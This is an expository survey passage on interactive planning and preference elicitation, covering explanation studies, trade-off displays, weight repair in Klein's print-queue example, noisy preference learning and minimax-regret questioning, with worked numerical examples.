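The example in *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* has two trucks with three units of fuel each, five packages and 11 properties, which produce ten minimal conflicts. Keeping the red truck off the road between the café and the packing station conflicts with carrying packages 0 and 2 in the same truck and, separately, with delivering package 4 to the post office. A user who asks for all three properties can resolve both conflicts by allowing the red truck on that road. Otherwise, they have to give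 up both the delivery and the shared truck.

Fouilhé and colleagues call such a choice a minimal correction set, meaning a set of goals whose removal makes the problem solvable, though removing only some of them would not. Each correction set must include at least one goal from every conflict. Users can learn from the conflicts why their request fails and from the correction sets which goals they could drop to make it solvable.

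### Whether the conflicts helped users

The tool's first evaluation involved six planning researchers at Saarland University, who knew the method but not the delivery example. Each property had a utility from 1 to 3, for a possible total of 14, and participants had up to ten attempts. The three participants who could ask questions all reached 9 points, after 6.3 attempts on average, and rated the explanations 3.66 out of 5 for helpfulness. The other three averaged 7.3 points, or 8.5 without one person who quit after five attempts. Most participants began with an impossible set of goals, which was the one situation the tool could not yet explain. The study was useful for finding that fault, but less useful for measuring a benefit, because each group had only three people.

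Eifler, Brandao and colleagues reported a much larger test with crowd workers in *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies* (2022). The three tasks were delivering packages with limited fuel, fitting a family's errands into an afternoon, and planning a Mars rover's observations. Each task had 100 participants, half of whom could ask questions. Participants had up to 30 minutes to find the most valuable combination of goals, and were paid £5 plus a bonus of up to £2.50. Each p-value in the table below is the probability of a difference between the groups' average scores at least as large as the one observed if the explanations had no effect.

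| Task | Goals | Minimal conflicts | p after 9 min | p after 18 min | p after 30 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries | 15 | 37 | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Parent's afternoon | 13 | 25 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Mars rover | 14 | 102 | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.88 |

Participants who saw explanations did better throughout the family task and in the later part of the delivery task. On the rover task, which had the most conflicts, the group without explanations eventually caught up. Participants who had used the tool before seemed to benefit more from explanations on that task, but the difference was still not significant. On average, participants rated the explanations about 6 out of 7 for helpfulness on all three tasks, including the rover task, where explanations made no clear difference to the result.

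The way the researchers selected participants may have exaggerated the benefit. They excluded anyone who could ask questions but never did, which removed a quarter of the first-time users in that group. They could not exclude similar people from the other group, because nobody in it could ask questions. If people who ignore a tool's features also try less hard, the comparison favoured the explanations.

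The study also gave participants fixed utilities, although the method is meant for people who have none. The planner did not know these numbers, so participants still had to work out which goals were compatible. The results suggest that conflicts help people find a good combination of goals when they know what each goal is worth, but don't show whether conflicts help people decide what their goals are worth.

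Participants' comments revealed other gaps. *Plan-Property Dependencies are Useful*, an earlier report by Eifler, Brandao and colleagues with 40 people per task, describes three users who did not know whether meeting one goal in a conflict ruled out all the others or just one. The definition implies that they have to give up only one, so the program should say "you can keep all but one of these". Users without explanations most often wanted to know about the model itself, such as whether they could leave a guitar at the music lesson. One asked why so many goals were incompatible with taking grandma shopping. A list of conflicts cannot answer that, because it shows which goals conflict but not why.

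The lists can also become very long. Fouilhé and colleagues' 2026 task had 19 goals, 224 minimal conflicts and 313 corrections. The 65 people who got their answers from fixed templates averaged 20.5 out of 27, and nine of them found the best combination within 15 minutes. Every participant had some form of explanation, so the study does not show how people would have done without one.

### Thresholds, frontiers and lists of conflicts

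Several of Eifler's participants had asked for a visual display. *Iterative Planning with MUGS Explanations* (Schmalz, Groß and colleagues, 2026) tested one, comparing the text list with a chart that marked the goals in each conflict, showed how many conflicts each goal was in, and shaded the pairs of goals that often conflicted. A third version kept the text list but did not compute an example plan at each step. Thirty people used each version, with 20 minutes for each of three tasks similar to Eifler's.

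No version was consistently better. Chart users rated one type of answer as more helpful, but they did not score higher. The only significant difference in scores favoured the version with example plans over the one without, and the paper reports it for the delivery task in one passage and for the family task in another. Schmalz and colleagues conclude that example plans offer no advantage once users can see the conflicts. The evidence does not support so strong a conclusion, because a study with groups of this size could easily miss a moderate benefit. Users also saw only which goals each plan met, not the plan itself. The practical reason to leave plans out is speed, since each took 25 seconds on average to compute, while checking a selection against the stored conflicts took a few seconds.

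Another option is to show all the Pareto-optimal plans at once, as a frontier of trade-offs. If the mover cares about breakage and the amount moved, these plans are staying at home, packing half and making two packed trips. The planner needs to measure both objectives, but the user does not have to assign them weights.

| Display | What the user has to provide | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
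| Table of thresholds | Utilities, and any probabilities they know | Joint changes to the inputs |
| Frontier of trade-offs | Objectives that the planner can measure | What the plans do in practice |
| List of conflicts | Goals that a plan either meets or does not | How narrowly a plan misses a goal |

Thresholds suit users who have given numerical utilities and want to know which ones to reconsider. A list of conflicts suits people who will say what they want but not what it is worth, such as the parent choosing between cooking dinner and the match. The list works less well when outcomes are uncertain, because the user first has to turn a goal like "nothing may break" into a limit on risk. It then shows that a plan with a 10.1 percent risk fails a 10 percent limit, but not that it nearly passes. Frontiers are best for quantities that people can compare but don't want to assign utilities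 to, at least when there are only a few objectives.

*Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (Chen, Truong and colleagues, 2025) combines a frontier with limits that the user can move. Its main example is brachytherapy, which treats cancer with radiation from inside the body. A clinician might want to cover more than 95 percent of a tumour, refuse to go below 90 percent, and limit the dose to the bladder. The program shows a few plans from the part of the frontier within these limits, and the clinician moves one limit at a time after seeing what is achievable. A separate sensitivity analysis searches just outside the limits for good plans the clinician may have overlooked.

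The researchers tested the system on three real patient cases and in a user study in which people chose AI-generated images for magazine covers. They report that it helped people decide more efficiently and with more confidence. Choosing a magazine cover carries little risk, so the user study is weak evidence about how clinicians would behave.

Even a complete frontier can leave out differences that matter to the user. *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (Mone, Osika and colleagues, 2026) points out that policies with nearly the same expected results can behave very differently, and proposes tools that highlight these cases. For example, two routes for the china might take the same time and have the same chance of breakage, although one goes over the mountain. A mover who hates mountain roads needs to see the routes as well as the totals to choose between them.

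A user's choice from a frontier also gives the planner information about utilities the user never stated. For example, if a mover values half a load at 6 and a full load at 10, choosing two packed trips implies that their utility for broken china is at least −70, while choosing to pack half implies that it is between −114 and −70.

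## Turning an objection into a change in the model

A choice from a frontier can go straight into the model as evidence about utilities. An objection usually can't, because somebody first has to work out which part of the model it concerns. A mover who rejects the plan to pack half the china might have any of these faults in mind:

| Objection | Likely fault | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| "I could drive twice." | A missing option | Add a plan with two trips |
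| "The road is smoother than that." | A wrong probability | Check the chance of breakage |
| "I'd lose the whole morning." | A missing objective | Add the mover's time |
| "One broken plate isn't a disaster." | A wrong weight or utility | Raise the value of broken china from −100 |
| "I never said it had to be one trip." | A wrong constraint | Drop the limit or make it a preference |

Real objections are often vaguer. "It's too risky" could mean that china breaks more often than the planner assumes, or that breakage would be worse. Doubling the 5 percent chance of breakage reduces the value of packing half from 0.7 to −4.6, and doubling the −100 utility of breakage reduces it to −4.3. The planner recommends staying at home in both cases, so the new plan doesn't show which one the user meant. The choice matters later because the probability applies only to this road and these boxes, while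 the utility affects every plan that could break china.

### What to suspect first

Klein proposed that his program, UTIL, follow scripts that check the most likely faults first. If the program wrongly ranks an option the user has just added, the script first looks for a missing objective. If adding one doesn't help, it checks the new objective's scale, and it checks the older weights last. He reasoned that those weights had already ranked the older options acceptably, but an objective on which all the older options were about equal could have been missing without anyone noticing.

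His example is a print-queue model that does not yet include the operator's time. When the operator adds copying to tape, the program ranks it second, just above expensive printing. The operator says this is wrong, and the program then takes these steps:

1. It asks what distinguishes copying from the other plans, apart from the objectives it already has. The operator answers that copying takes extra operator time.
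2. It asks whether this belongs under an existing objective. The operator says no.
3. It asks how important operator time is compared with clearing time. The operator says half as important, which gives it a weight of 0.1 after rescaling.
4. It asks how many minutes copying takes (10) and how many the best plan takes (0.1).
5. It suggests that the other plans take about as long as the best one, and the operator agrees.

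Copying drops to fourth place, which the operator accepts. The assumption in the last step saves six questions but is wrong for installing a new printer, which takes 180 minutes. Klein accepted such errors because the user could correct them later. This one does no harm because installing a printer ranks last anyway.

Changing an existing weight could have hidden the fault. In the model without operator time, raising turnaround's share of the owner's satisfaction from 50 to 63 percent also puts copying fourth, behind the same three plans. But if the computer room then bought a machine that loads tapes by itself, the model with operator time would move copying up to second, while the model with the altered weight would leave it fourth.

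Klein suggested other rules for choosing what to check:

- If an established model ranks familiar options wrongly, suspect the weights.
- If two options score the same on an objective, don't change its weight to reorder them. Disk and cheap printing both get full marks for cost, so no weight on cost can put cheap printing ahead.
- If the user changes the weights drastically, they probably have another situation in mind, such as a queue that is almost full.
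- If somebody entered a number recently and the choice is now wrong, check that number again.

These rules are plausible but as untested as the rest of Klein's proposal.

They also don't cover users who misunderstand what the actions do. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) describes a supervisor who wants a machine to reach a safe state rather than an unsafe one. Each state has its own switch, and the supervisor has mixed them up. They reward the machine for pressing the switch they believe is safe, and it ends up in the unsafe state. Adjusting the reward cannot satisfy them, because any reward that produced the right result would look wrong to them.

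Mechergui and Sreedharan instead represent what the user expects to happen as limits on how often a policy should visit certain states. The limit for the unsafe state would be zero, and would apply whichever switch leads there. So before a program edits any weights, it should ask the user what outcome they wanted.

### Repairing an explanation

A user who already knows which number is wrong can start the repair from the explanation. Klein's example is a manager whose company wants to cut costs. The manager displays the weights, highlights the 0.2 for material cost and presses a key marked FIX. The program prompts the manager to enter how many times as important cost is now, and the manager enters 2.

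The program sets the weight to 0.4 and divides the remaining 0.6 among the other objectives in their old proportions of 5 to 2 to 1. The owner's satisfaction gets 0.375, clearing time 0.15 and the operator's time 0.075. Within satisfaction, turnaround and form still count equally, so they get 0.1875 each.

| Plan | Old total | New total |
|---|---|---|
| Move to disk | 0.850 | 0.888 |
| Expensive printing | 0.800 | 0.700 |
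| Cheap printing | 0.780 | 0.835 |
| Copy to tape | 0.760 | 0.820 |

Cheap printing and copying move above expensive printing, and the other plans keep their order. The program shows the manager both rankings.

Rescaling the other weights in proportion saves the manager from restating them, but it assumes that the manager wants them all reduced by the same proportion. The manager might be willing to use more of the operator's time to save paper, but not to make the owner less satisfied. "Twice as important" is also ambiguous. Doubling cost's share shrank the other shares, so cost, which used to count the same as clearing time, now counts 2.7 times as much. If the manager meant that cost should count twice as much relative to everything else, its weight should be 0.33. The ranking would be the same here, but it might differ in a closer decision.

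### How little one comparison proves

Suppose the manager had said only "I prefer cheap to expensive printing." The two plans take the same operator time. On the scales from 0 to 1, cheap printing is 0.6 better on cost and 0.2 worse on each of turnaround, form and clearing time. The remark is therefore true of any weights that satisfy

0.6 × w(cost) ≥ 0.2 × [w(turnaround) + w(form) + w(clearing time)].

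The weight on cost must be at least a third of the other three weights combined. Those weights add up to 0.7 in the original model, so a cost weight of 0.2 is slightly too low. If the other weights stay in proportion, raising it to about 0.226 is enough.

Doubling the weight on cost goes much further than the remark justifies. Once the weight passes 0.25, copying the file to tape also ranks above printing it on expensive paper, although the manager has said nothing about tape. Above 0.47, even deleting the file ranks above printing it on expensive paper.

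The remark would also hold if the weight on cost stayed at 0.2, the three weights on the other side fell from a combined 0.7 to 0.6, and the weight on the operator's time rose by 0.1, so the remark doesn't have to be about cost.

The same reasoning applies to any comparison under an additive value function. If a user prefers option a to option b, then

Σ wᵢ × [vᵢ(a) − vᵢ(b)] ≥ 0.

This is a linear constraint on the weights. If each possible set of weights is a point in space, the constraint rules out every point on one side of a flat boundary. Further comparisons shrink the remaining region. Linear programming, a standard method for optimising within such boundaries, can find weights that fit all the answers so far. Blythe (2002), in *Visual Exploration and Incremental Utility Elicitation*, used it in a system called VEIL, which updates its estimate of the user's utilities after each comparison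 and marks the options on a display accordingly. In his experiments, VEIL soon made good suggestions.

A single comparison can leave the recommendation open. The manager's remark rules out expensive printing as the only best plan, but either disk or cheap printing still could be. With the original weights and cost raised to 0.226, the recommendation is disk. With weights of 0.45 for turnaround, 0.25 for cost and 0.1 for each of the others, which also fit the remark, the recommendation is cheap printing.

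### When answers are noisy or nothing fits

Treating comparisons as strict constraints assumes that people always answer correctly. If a tired operator gives one wrong answer, the program may rule out the right weights permanently, or find that no weights fit at all. The alternative is to keep a probability for each possible set of weights and update it after each answer. A common model of a fallible user is

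P(user prefers a to b | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × [V(a) − V(b)])),

where V is the total under weights w, and β measures how consistently the user's answers follow those totals. At β = 0 the answers are random, and a large β means the user nearly always picks the option with the higher total.

Suppose the program initially assigns equal probability to the manager's original weights and the revised ones, with cost at 0.4. Cheap printing scores 0.02 lower than expensive printing under the original weights and 0.135 higher under the revised ones. If β is 10, a manager with the original weights would say 45 percent of the time that they prefer cheap printing, and one with the revised weights would say so 79 percent of the time. After the remark, the program should put the probability of the revised weights at 64 percent. A second, independent answer of the same kind would raise it to 76 percent.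 A strict constraint would have eliminated the original weights after the first remark, even though the two options differ by only 0.02 under those weights.

A program may mistake a fault in its model for noise. Cheap printing is better than microfiche on four of the five measures and equal on the other, so no weights can explain why an operator keeps choosing microfiche. The file's owner may want a copy for the archive, which isn't one of the objectives, or the program may score microfiche too low on form. A program with a fixed β would keep adjusting its weights to fit the answers as well as it could.

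Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, estimate β together with the weights. In their example, a person repeatedly pushes a robot's arm down to keep cups close to the table, but the robot's model has no objective for height above the table. The pushes look almost random under every set of weights, so the estimate of β falls. The robot can then treat the pushes as a sign that an objective is missing, rather than learning the wrong weights from them.

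This works only if the existing objectives explain the user's behaviour badly. Bobu and colleagues point out that a model with many objectives can usually explain one correction fairly well, even if the explanation is wrong. The user may have to make many different corrections before no single set of weights fits them all. They tested the method only on planning a robot's movements, with few possible objectives.

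Even when the right objective is in the model, one correction can have several explanations. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, give the example of someone who drags a robot's arm away from a laptop. The drag also moves the arm away from the edge of the table, lengthens its path and changes its posture. They cite earlier work that reduced unintended learning by updating only the feature that had changed most. In the print queue, that rule would attribute a preference for cheap printing to cost, which is a reasonable guess but could be wrong.

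Their own solution is to keep the robot's motion the same while the user moves the objects around it. If the user moves only the laptop, the laptop must be the reason for the correction. In one test, a cup that the robot didn't need to avoid stood beside the laptop. Corrections to the arm didn't teach any of the four learning programs that only the laptop mattered, but one program learned this well when the researchers moved the laptop instead. The researchers made all the corrections themselves, so the test doesn't show whether ordinary users would find this way of correcting a robot natural.

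### Repairing an objective, a fact or a constraint

Much recent work on wrong objectives tries to repair what the user wrote without starting again. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the original reward and learn a correction to add to it:

repaired reward = original reward + correction.

The program first finds a policy that does well on the current reward. It then compares runs of that policy with runs of a reference policy, such as one based on past practice, and asks the user which run they prefer. If the original reward already ranks the two runs as the user does, the program tries to keep its correction to the reward close to zero for both runs. If not, it tries to lower the reward for the rejected run before raising the reward for the preferred one. It follows both rules less strictly over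 time, in case the assumptions behind them are wrong.

In one of their simulations, a planner sets lockdown rules during a pandemic. The original reward omits the political downside of lockdowns, so the planner keeps strict rules in place even when few people are infected. The researchers also tested insulin doses, motorway traffic and a simple gardening game. In all four settings, their method matched or beat the alternatives, including learning a reward from scratch. The users were simulated, with answers drawn from the true reward.

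This kind of repair has a drawback in a system that has to explain its advice, because the correction is a neural network and can stop the excessive lockdowns without revealing that political cost was the missing objective. To tell an official why the advice changed, somebody would have to find and name that objective, as Klein's operator did with operator time.

A program can also name an objective that the user has neglected. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) study people who teach a robot to carry a cup by demonstrating the task. If the cup stays equally upright in every demonstration, the person was probably paying attention to its angle. If the cup's distance from a laptop varies widely, the person may not care about the laptop, or may have been too busy with the cup to think about it. The robot tells the person which objective it is uncertain about and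 asks for more demonstrations with that objective in mind.

Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. The new demonstrations improved the learned reward only when the robot named the objective, by an average of 0.021 on a normalised scale. The learned reward got worse by 0.018 when the robot gave no guidance and by 0.016 when it only showed how it currently behaved. These differences are small, and the robot always named the right objective, which it might not do in practice. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) proposes using the same kind of diagnosis to correct the robot's initial estimate of the weights and to choose which comparisons to ask about.

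Objections about facts need different treatment, because users can be wrong about the facts. *Knowing When to Yield* (2026) describes an agent that updates its beliefs directly from what it observes but treats a user's correction as a hypothesis. The agent keeps the hypothesis open until its other information confirms or contradicts the correction, or until the agent has checked.

Suppose the mover says packed china is safe because they have driven it five times without breaking any. If the chance of breakage is 5 percent per trip, all five trips would be safe 77 percent of the time, and at 10 percent they would all be safe 59 percent of the time. The mover's experience is therefore weak evidence, and the program should not set the chance of breakage to zero because of it.

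Zhang and colleagues repaired overly strict constraints by adding exceptions. For example, if a traveller asks for restaurants rated at least 3.8 but would accept 3.3 if meals cost less than $30, the repaired constraint admits restaurants that meet either condition. Across 88 travel requests, adding one correct exception raised the share of plans that simulated users accepted from 12 to 55 percent, with the same planner. Dropping all the stated preferences reduced the share to 8 percent, because the planner then had too many bad plans to choose from. So when a user objects to a constraint, a program should find out what they would want in return for relaxing it.

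### Petra changes her mind

POET and PlanScan, two programs from the University of Kentucky, let a user revise preferences while looking at a policy. *Interactive Preferences and Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Williams, Bailey and colleagues, 2005) describes both programs, using university course planning as the example.

POET collects students' preferences and offers a few archetypes to start from, such as wanting to go to graduate school, to work in industry or to "party like a rock star". Each comes with preferences that the student can accept or adjust. The party archetype, for instance, includes a strong dislike of morning classes. Someone who has never thought about their preferences may find it easier to disagree with an example than to fill in a blank form.

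POET stores preferences as trees, because a student's preference about one thing may depend on another. A student might like a professor for one subject but not for another, so the tree branches on the professor and then on the subject. The student rates each complete branch on a scale from "must not have" to "must have". The two extremes are hard constraints, and the steps between them count as −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, although the student never sees these numbers. To value a state, POET finds the branch that applies in each tree and adds up the ratings. It assumes that students are indifferent to anything they haven't mentioned.

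PlanScan displays the resulting policy one step at a time. It shows the current state on the left, then a button for each possible action, with the recommended one in bold. When the user picks an action, the possible next states appear as rectangles, with larger ones for more likely states and colours from dark blue for very good to dark red for very bad. The user can open a rectangle to see what would change, move forward into that state, or go back. They can also try an action that the policy doesn't recommend, jump ahead through several actions, or follow the probability of reaching a subgoal. Each plan stays open in its own tab with the preferences that produced it.

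In the paper's example, Petra, a computer science student, wants to take a course in artificial intelligence (AI). She doesn't want to take programming languages, because she has heard she would have to speak in every class. The planner recommends the AI course. While looking through the plan with her adviser, she sees that she has a low chance of getting a B or better in AI, because she got Cs in logic and discrete mathematics. Her chances in programming languages are much better. She decides that speaking in class isn't so bad, raises her rating for programming languages and lowers her rating for AI. The new plan recommends programming languages.

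Suppose, with invented numbers, that Petra rates AI at 2, programming languages at −2, and a B or better in either course at 2. If her chance of a B or better is 0.3 in AI and 0.9 in programming languages, AI scores 2 + 0.6 = 2.6 and programming languages scores −2 + 1.8 = −0.2. If she lowers only her rating of AI, to 1, AI still scores higher, at 1.6. If she raises only her rating of programming languages, to 0, that course scores 1.8, still below AI's 2.6. If she makes both changes, programming languages scores higher, by 1.8 to 1.6. A student who tried one change at a time might conclude that her preferences made no difference.

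Petra may have changed the wrong part of the model. She learned a probability from the plan and responded by changing her ratings of the courses. If speaking bothers her less than she thought, her new ratings are accurate. But if she still prefers AI and cares more about her grades than she had said, she should have changed the rating for a good grade instead. In that case, her new course ratings would steer her away from AI even after she had improved her logic.

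Williams and colleagues conjecture that this way of working "leads to better plans and happier users", but their paper reports no user test. The story of Petra, a fictional student, illustrates how the programs are meant to work and is not evidence that they help anyone.

### Previewing, saving and undoing a revision

A local repair can easily cause a new fault elsewhere. In *Seeing Is Not Planning* (2026), AI models tried to repair failed solutions to planning puzzles after seeing pictures of the faults. Of 417 first repair attempts, 175 fixed the pictured fault, but 132 of those failed somewhere else. The models were repairing plans rather than a user's preferences, but changing a preference weight carries a similar risk because every option depends on it.

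Suppose an operator thinks cheap printing should rank above disk because its output arrives sooner, and raises turnaround's share of the owner's satisfaction from 50 to 75 percent. Cheap printing now beats disk by 0.78 to 0.775, but the change also causes three reversals the operator did not ask for. Expensive printing scores 0.80 and becomes the recommendation, and punched cards and microfiche both move above deleting the file.

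A program should therefore preview the effect of a change before saving it. Klein's program would show the old and new rankings, but only after announcing that the new weights applied "from now on". The preview also has to cover more than the current recommendation. Doubling the weight on cost leaves disk in first place, so a manager who looked only at the winner would think nothing had changed. But the next time the owner's disk space is full, the program will recommend cheap printing instead of expensive printing. The doubling reverses only two of the 28 pairs formed by the eight plans, so a short warning could list both.

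Saved versions make it easier to experiment. POET's tabs let a student return to an earlier plan and recover the preferences behind it, which is a basic form of undo. PlanScan's back button only returns to an earlier step in the same plan. A program that recorded each objection with the number changed in response would make undoing safer still. A manager who raised the weight on cost during a spending freeze could then find and reverse that change when the freeze ended, without losing later corrections.

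The program should also ask the user how widely a change applies. An operator who stops trying to please a file's owner because the queue is about to overflow hasn't changed their general priorities, so the new weights belong in a separate value function for emergencies, which Klein's design allowed for. For changes that apply generally, the program can keep a set of past decisions that the user approved, recalculate them with the new model, and show any that come out differently. The user can then accept the new results or reconsider the change.

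## Deciding whether to ask a question or show another plan

Checking a revision against past decisions takes the user's time, and so does answering a question or reading a plan. Most people will put up with only a few rounds of this, so each one has to be worth the time. The program can ask about a preference directly, or it can show a complete plan and see how the user reacts. A question gets a specific answer if the user already knows it. A plan takes longer to read, but it can prompt an objection that nobody thought to ask about.

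### Preferences that form while people look at options

People often notice a preference only when a plan violates it. *User-Involved Preference Elicitation for Product Search and Recommender Systems* (Pu and Chen, 2008) gives the example of a traveller who has no view on where to change planes until an itinerary sends them through an airport they dislike. In one of Pu and Chen's earlier studies, every participant changed at least one initial preference while searching for a product. Researchers call such preferences constructed because people work them out as they learn what is available. The Mars rover scientists also settled their goals by looking at proposals.

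Users who are asked a question too early may give a wrong answer or none at all. *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions* (Viappiani, Faltings and Pu, 2011) describes a student looking for an unfurnished place to live. A program asks whether she would like a room, a studio or an apartment. She has no preference, but she thinks apartments are the most likely to be unfurnished, so she says "apartment". The program then passes over the place that would have suited her best, an unfurnished studio five minutes from the university.

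Example critiquing avoids this by showing the user real options to criticise. It works much better if the program stores the criticisms. Suppose the student first sees a furnished room and asks for something unfurnished, so the program shows her an apartment 14 minutes away. She asks for something closer and gets one for 800 francs a month, then asks for something cheaper and gets the 14-minute apartment again. A program that only searches for something similar to the last example can repeat this cycle forever, but one that adds each criticism to a model of her preferences soon reaches the studio.

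The Automated Travel Assistant, an early system with such a model that Linden, Hanks and Lesh described in 1997, also showed travellers extreme examples, such as the cheapest flight or the earliest departure, to make them aware of the range. Pu and Chen object that extreme options appeal to few people and can discourage users from asking for a feature at all. Someone who wants a sharper camera may give up after seeing one with four times the resolution, weight and price.

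They recommend showing options that are not the best under the current model but would become the best if the user added one more preference. Suppose an operator has told the print-queue program only that material cost and clearing time matter equally. The three best plans are then moving the file to disk, deleting it and copying it to tape, all of which are slow or useless for the file's owner. Cheap printing ranks fourth, but it would overtake disk if turnaround received more than about 43 percent of the weight. Showing cheap printing gives the operator a reason to mention turnaround.

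Viappiani and colleagues compared the two approaches on simulated users with nine preferences each. In a catalogue of 200 options, extreme examples uncovered 22 percent of the preferences, while their method's suggestions uncovered more than 90 percent. The comparison favoured their method because the simulated users mentioned a preference only when it would make a displayed option the best, and the method selects suggestions by that same condition.

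Their tests with real students are more convincing. In an online housing search with 63 active users, those who saw suggestions added an average of 1.46 preferences during the search, compared with 0.64 for those who saw only the best matches. In a supervised study, 40 students searched twice and then went through all 100 flats to find their true favourite. Of those who searched first without suggestions, 45 percent had found it after that search and 80 percent after a second search with suggestions. Among those who had suggestions first, the share fell from 72 percent to 67 percent after a second search without them, so practice alone probably doesn't explain the first group's improvement. Both versions showed six flats at a time, so the study is evidence about which options to show, but it didn't compare showing options with asking questions.

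The number of examples matters too. Pu and Chen give a formula for how many options a program must display to be sure of including the user's favourite when its model is slightly wrong:

t = ((1 + ε) / (1 − ε))^d,

where d is the number of stated preferences and ε is the largest proportional error in each. With errors of up to 20 percent, five preferences require about 8 options and ten require about 58. A shopper can skim 58 cameras, but few people would read 58 travel itineraries, so a planner with a complicated user needs a better model before it can rely on displays.

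### The plan with the smallest possible regret

To decide whether it needs to know more, a program can calculate how badly its current recommendation might turn out. The regret of a plan is the amount by which it falls short of the best plan available. If the program doesn't know the user's weights, it can find the plan's largest regret over all the weights that remain possible:

MR(x) = max [V_w(y) − V_w(x)],

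where the maximum runs over every alternative y and every set of weights w that fits the user's answers so far. The minimax regret plan is the one whose worst shortfall is smallest.

Here are the four best print-queue plans, using the scores from Klein's tables:

| Plan | Worst shortfall with weights unknown | Worst shortfall if turnaround gets at most 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Move to disk (dasd) | 0.60 | 0.15 |
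| Expensive printing | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Cheap printing | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Copy to tape | 0.60 | 0.525 |

The four plans tie if we know nothing about the weights. Disk does worst if only turnaround matters, scoring 0.4 to expensive printing's 1. Expensive printing does worst if only cost matters, and cheap printing does worst if only clearing time matters.

Once the operator says that turnaround should get at most a quarter of the weight, disk can lose by no more than 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15. It loses by that much if the rest of the weight goes to the operator's time and the form of the output, on which disk and expensive printing score the same. The limit on turnaround doesn't reduce the most that either printing plan can lose by, because their worst cases involve other objectives. Disk is now the clear choice, although the program still has almost no information about the other four weights.

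Minimax regret is less cautious than choosing the plan with the best worst case. Suppose the mover can say only that half a load of china is worth between 4 and 10. Packing half is then worth between −1.2 and 4.5, and staying at home is worth 0. Staying at home has the better worst case. Minimax regret instead selects packing half, because staying could leave the mover 4.5 points worse off than packing half, while packing half could leave them at most 1.2 points worse off than staying.

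### Choosing the next question

A question is worth asking only if an answer could reduce the largest regret of the plan the program would recommend. In *Constraint-Based Optimization and Utility Elicitation Using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006) developed several ways of choosing such questions and found that some needed few questions. One of the most successful is the current solution strategy, which *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) explains. Using this strategy, the program considers only the inputs that affect the current recommendation or the rival plan that could beat it by the most, and asks about the input that could reduce the regret furthest.

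In the print queue, that means asking about turnaround first, the only objective on which expensive printing beats disk. Suppose the program asks whether turnaround should get more than half of the weight. If the operator says no, disk's worst shortfall drops from 0.6 to 0.3. If the operator says yes, expensive printing becomes the safer choice, with a worst shortfall of 0.2. By contrast, learning that the operator's time should get at most a tenth of the weight would leave the worst shortfall of all four plans at 0.6.

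Few operators think in shares of a total, but the program can get similar information by showing the disk and expensive printing plans side by side. The operator would choose between having the output now on $100 worth of paper and having it half an hour later for almost nothing. Either choice rules out enough weights to reduce the smallest worst shortfall to 0.2, so showing this pair of plans works at least as well as asking the abstract question.

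The program can stop when the remaining regret is small enough. *RIGA* (2023) defines a tolerance for this. If the tolerance is zero, the program continues until the recommendation is certain to be the best. Suppose the operator has limited turnaround to a quarter of the weight and then says that cost and clearing time each deserve at least a sixth. Disk's largest regret is then zero, so no further answer about the weights could change the recommendation. The program never had to ask about the operator's time or the form of the output.

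All of this assumes that the user's answers are correct. For users who make mistakes, *Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization* (2020) instead uses expected regret, which is the average regret over the possible weights according to their probabilities.

### Questions about the rewards in a policy

*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) extends the method to plans that are policies. The unknowns are the rewards for taking each action in each state, and the program looks for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret over the rewards that remain possible. It asks questions of the form "is this reward at least b?", where b is the midpoint of the reward's possible range, so either answer halves that range. A program can also phrase such a question as a gamble.

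The program chooses which reward to ask about by multiplying the width of each reward's range by the discounted frequency with which the policy visits the state and takes the action that earn that reward. It does the same for the strongest rival policy and picks the reward with the largest result. Khan and colleagues used the same frequencies to select reasons for an explanation, so a reward that matters to the explanation will often be worth asking about.

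Regan and Boutilier tested this on 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each. The program found a near-optimal policy after fewer than 50 questions on average, and could prove it had the best one after fewer than 100. By then it had removed only about a third of the original uncertainty about the rewards. A simpler strategy, which always asked about the reward with the widest range of possible values, removed 84 percent of the uncertainty but reduced the regret more slowly, because many of its questions were about rewards that hardly affected the choice of policy.

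In a larger test, the program allocated computing resources between two servers. It needed about 200 questions to bring the regret close to zero, and these covered only 12 percent of the 900 combinations of state and action. That many questions may be reasonable when servers compute the answers by simulation, but no mover would answer them all. The experiments also assumed that every answer was correct.

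Das, Doppa and colleagues (2018), in *Preference-Guided Planning*, let a planner ask its questions in the middle of the search. Their planner breaks a large task into smaller ones, as a builder might divide a house into foundations, walls and a roof. At each step it estimates how promising each way of dividing the task is, and turns the estimates into probabilities. It then calculates their entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread:

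entropy = Σ p × log(1/p).

The entropy is about 1.10 when three methods are equally promising, and 0.39 when one has a probability of 0.9 and the other two have 0.05 each. The planner consults an expert only when the entropy exceeds a threshold, and the expert can give a rule that applies to many later steps. Das and colleagues report that this made planning faster and better and required less work from the expert.

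A planner that uses entropy to decide when to ask can still waste a question. If three methods are equally good, entropy is at its maximum, but the planner loses nothing by picking one at random. Regret is zero here, so it is the better guide to whether an answer matters. But the planner can calculate entropy at each step, before it has any complete plans to compare.

### Testing questions against plans

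The ReSHAPE study by Zhang and colleagues compares asking and showing most directly. An AI agent receives a travel or shopping request and can revise it before handing it to a separate planner. The agent has ten units of feedback and uses one each time it asks the simulated user a question or shows them a plan.

Each simulated user has six hidden preferences, which the program combines into a utility for every possible plan. The user accepts a plan if it meets their one non-negotiable requirement and its utility is no more than 0.05 below that of the best plan the original request allowed. A language model puts the user's reactions into words without revealing any numbers.

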